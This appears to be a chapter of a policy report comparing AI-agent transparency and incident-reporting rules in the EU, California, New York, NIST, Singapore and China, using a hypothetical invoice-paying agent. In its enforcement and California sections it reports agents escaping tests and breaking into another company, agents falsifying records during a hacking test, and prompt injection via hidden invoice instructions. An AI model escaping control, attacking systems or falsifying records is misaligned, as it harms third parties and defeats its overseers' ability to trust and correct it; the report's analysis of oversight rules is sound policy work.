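In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists internal assistants used by trained staff, such as one for ordering equipment, among the cases that generally need no notice because users already know what they are using. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, agents should identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, including authorisation. A clear label on the clerk's payment approval screen would satisfy both. AKOS also rejects notices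 hidden in terms of use and vague phrases such as "I am a digital assistant".

Article 50 protects people, so it does little for websites. The guidelines exclude background exchanges between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person. The invoice agent could probably download a PDF from a supplier's website without identifying itself, so the article wouldn't have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

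Free and open-source systems must also comply with Article 50, but components that aren't themselves AI systems are exempt. A developer that publishes only a harness might claim this exemption, but the claim would be weak for something like OpenClaw, which people install and use as a complete assistant.

A separate part of the article requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with exceptions such as standard editing. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The invoice agent was released in March, so the firm's extra time has just run out for any emails the rule covers.

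### High-risk agents and the new dates

The Act requires much more of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets essential services. Providers must keep a technical file for the authorities and design these systems to record events automatically. They must give deployers instructions that cover the systems' accuracy, limitations and how people should oversee them. These instructions are the closest thing in the Act to a compulsory agent card.

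Providers of stand-alone systems were due to comply in August 2026, and providers of AI in regulated products a year later, but the EU postponed both dates a few days before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amending law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up the bodies that would check compliance.

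Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if their providers substantially modify them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That test suits a machine with a fixed design better than an agent whose harness changes every day. Each release may be minor, but after a year the agent could have new tools and a different model.

The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't among the listed uses. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent technology, notes that an agent's classification depends on its job and can change with its purpose, data or tools. If the wholesaler connected its payroll folder and asked the agent to rank staff for promotion, the agent would be doing high-risk work. Once the rules apply, the wholesaler could then take on the provider's duties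 because it changed the agent's purpose. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* to help companies decide such cases.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets these limits, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

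- 15 days in most cases.
- 10 days if someone has died.
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider may send an incomplete initial report, but it must notify the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later examination of the causes. Agent developers, who are used to repairing faults within hours, would need to stop the agent, save the exact versions and logs, and notify the authority before experimenting. In practice, these reports will also have to wait for the new dates, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

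### Enforcement and the planned investigations

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The limit is the higher of these two amounts for large companies, and the lower for small and medium-sized firms that break the rules on AI systems.

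Who supervises an agent depends on who made its model. Orrick reports that the AI Office alone supervises most systems built by the same company, or group of companies, as the underlying model, which would include Claude Code. National authorities supervise agents like the wholesaler's, whose developer uses another company's model. Many of those authorities started late. 高 reports that by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

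The Hugging Face break-in may become the first major test of the new powers. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained at the time that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, including whether the agents had affected anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

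It isn't clear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a product on the market, but the Commission's transparency guidelines add that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

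OpenAI could argue that it meant to run an isolated test and never planned to release the main model involved. The Commission could answer that the agents broke into a real company's computers, and that OpenAI sells other models whose risks it has to manage. Stanciuc also reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, companies would have the fewest duties to disclose incidents involving their newest and least-tested agents.

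### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. They must follow it, review it every year, and publish and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and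 why.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts.

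New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It will also require large developers to publish a framework, but will give them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws concern the model, so the accounting-software firm has no duties under either unless it trains a frontier model itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An agent that pays a hundred fraudulent invoices would cause far less harm than that. A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training may also miss capable models as developers learn to train them more efficiently.

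### Proposals in Congress and California's lawsuit

The main federal proposals were still drafts or bills in late 2026. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

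The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording matters because a federal law that replaced SB 53 without an equivalent duty to publish would leave the public with less information than it gets now.

The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a different proposal, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The public now depends on voluntary arrangements for this information, such as METR's heavily redacted study at Anthropic. The proposal would reveal more about the agents AI companies use internally, but not about the ones they sell.

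On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A lawsuit can reveal more than a public report, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. But lawsuits are slow, and a judge may keep much of the evidence confidential.

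### NIST's voluntary work on agents

In January 2026, NIST's AI standards centre, then called CAISI, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed a month later. It has three parts: helping industry write technical standards, removing obstacles to shared protocols, and researching agents' identity and security.

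NIST has since published its tenets for agent identity and, with two other agencies, the October practices for incidents. Neither creates a legal duty, and NIST cannot fine a company that ignores them. Courts and customers may still hold developers to such documents.

The research part includes security evaluations that NIST wants to use for "consumer comparison". A common test would help the wholesaler, which can't compare two agents when each vendor has designed its own test. NIST could publish one without any new law, but a vendor could keep a poor score private.

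### Singapore and China

Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is meant mainly for companies that deploy agents, a group the American laws don't cover. Under the framework, these companies should limit what an agent can reach before they deploy it, make named people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do and which data it can access. A deployer could use these points as questions for its vendor, though the framework doesn't require the vendor to answer.

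China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, some visible and others hidden in the file. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover the harness and its later updates as well as the model, but the announcement doesn't yet require agent developers to do anything.

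### What the wholesaler still can't demand

The table compares the main instruments as they stand in December 2026.

| Instrument | Who must disclose | To whom | Status and deadlines | Does it reach the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model rules | Model provider | Regulators, developers and, for the training summary, the public | Enforceable since August 2026 | Only its model |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Agent developer | People the agent deals with | In force since August 2026; notice by the first contact | Yes |
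| AI Act, high-risk rules | Agent developer | Authorities and deployers | From December 2027 or August 2028; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Not while it only pays invoices |
| SB 53 | Large model developers | The public and a state office | In force since January 2026; incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | Only its model |
| RAISE Act | Large model developers | The public and a state office | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Only its model |
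| NIST and Singapore | Nobody | – | Voluntary | Yes, as advice |

General laws fill some of the gaps. If the agent leaks personal data, the EU's data protection law can require the wholesaler to notify a regulator within 72 hours. If the firm sells the agent as software that customers install, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires it to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and to inform affected users. These duties took effect in September 2026. From December 2027, the firm will also need a list of the software's components, although it won't have to publish it.

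Even so, none of these laws gives the wholesaler a right to most of the facts it needs before it switches on the payment tool:

| Fact | Closest legal duty | Why the duty falls short |
|---|---|---|
| How often hidden instructions in invoices succeed | Evaluation results under Article 53 | They concern the model and go to regulators |
| Whether code or only the prompt enforces the payment limit | Technical file for high-risk systems | The agent isn't high-risk |
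| Which model version, host and harness the agent uses today | Integration documentation under Annex XII | The firm needn't pass it on, and it doesn't cover the harness |
| Whether a remote tool has changed since approval | None specific to tools | The operator may have no contract with the wholesaler |
| How many wrong payments the agent has made for other customers | Incident reports under Article 73 or SB 53 | The agent isn't high-risk, and the losses aren't catastrophic |
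| Who audited the agent, and what the firm removed from the report | Transparency reports under SB 53 | They cover frontier models |

The wholesaler can ask for all of this in its contract, but a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get it.

### The case for mandatory templates

A law could require every agent developer to fill in the same disclosure card. Developers have had time to disclose voluntarily, but Staufer and colleagues still found more than half of the safety fields in their Index empty.

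If the law required every firm to report its failure rate, firms would also no longer be penalized for being honest about theirs. The wholesaler could compare the rates, and a firm that now publishes nothing might lose the sale. The EU already has a compulsory template for training summaries, so the method isn't new.

Companies reply that governments would mandate the wrong design. In a 2025 proposal on transparency for frontier developers, Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Agents change at least as fast. A template from early 2024 would have required details about the model and perhaps nothing about skills or MCP servers, which later became common routes for attacks. Researchers and industry groups still use several incompatible scales for autonomy, and a law that adopted one now could lock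 in a poor choice for years. A small vendor might also spend its limited security budget on paperwork.

The EU's experience with high-risk systems supports part of this argument. Legislators set dates before the technical standards existed, the standards came late, and the EU had to postpone the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only once standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the member states rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Fixed dates help companies plan and stop anyone from delaying the law by delaying the standards.

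But the objection applies much more strongly to rules about how to build an agent than to questions about what it does. A law could require developers to report how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded, which version they tested and which safeguards were on. Those questions would have made sense in 2024 and don't favour any particular harness. Standards bodies could define the tests and revise them every year, while the law set only the duty to answer and the penalty for a false answer. Small firms could use a shorter form, as the amended AI Act already allows for the technical documentation of high-risk systems.

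Legislators would still have to decide who sees the answers. Every customer could see the attack success rates and payment controls, while only the regulator and the companies that can repair the flaw could see the text of working attacks. The accounting-software firm already has its figure of six successful attacks in 300, so reporting it would take almost no extra work, though the firm might lose some customers.
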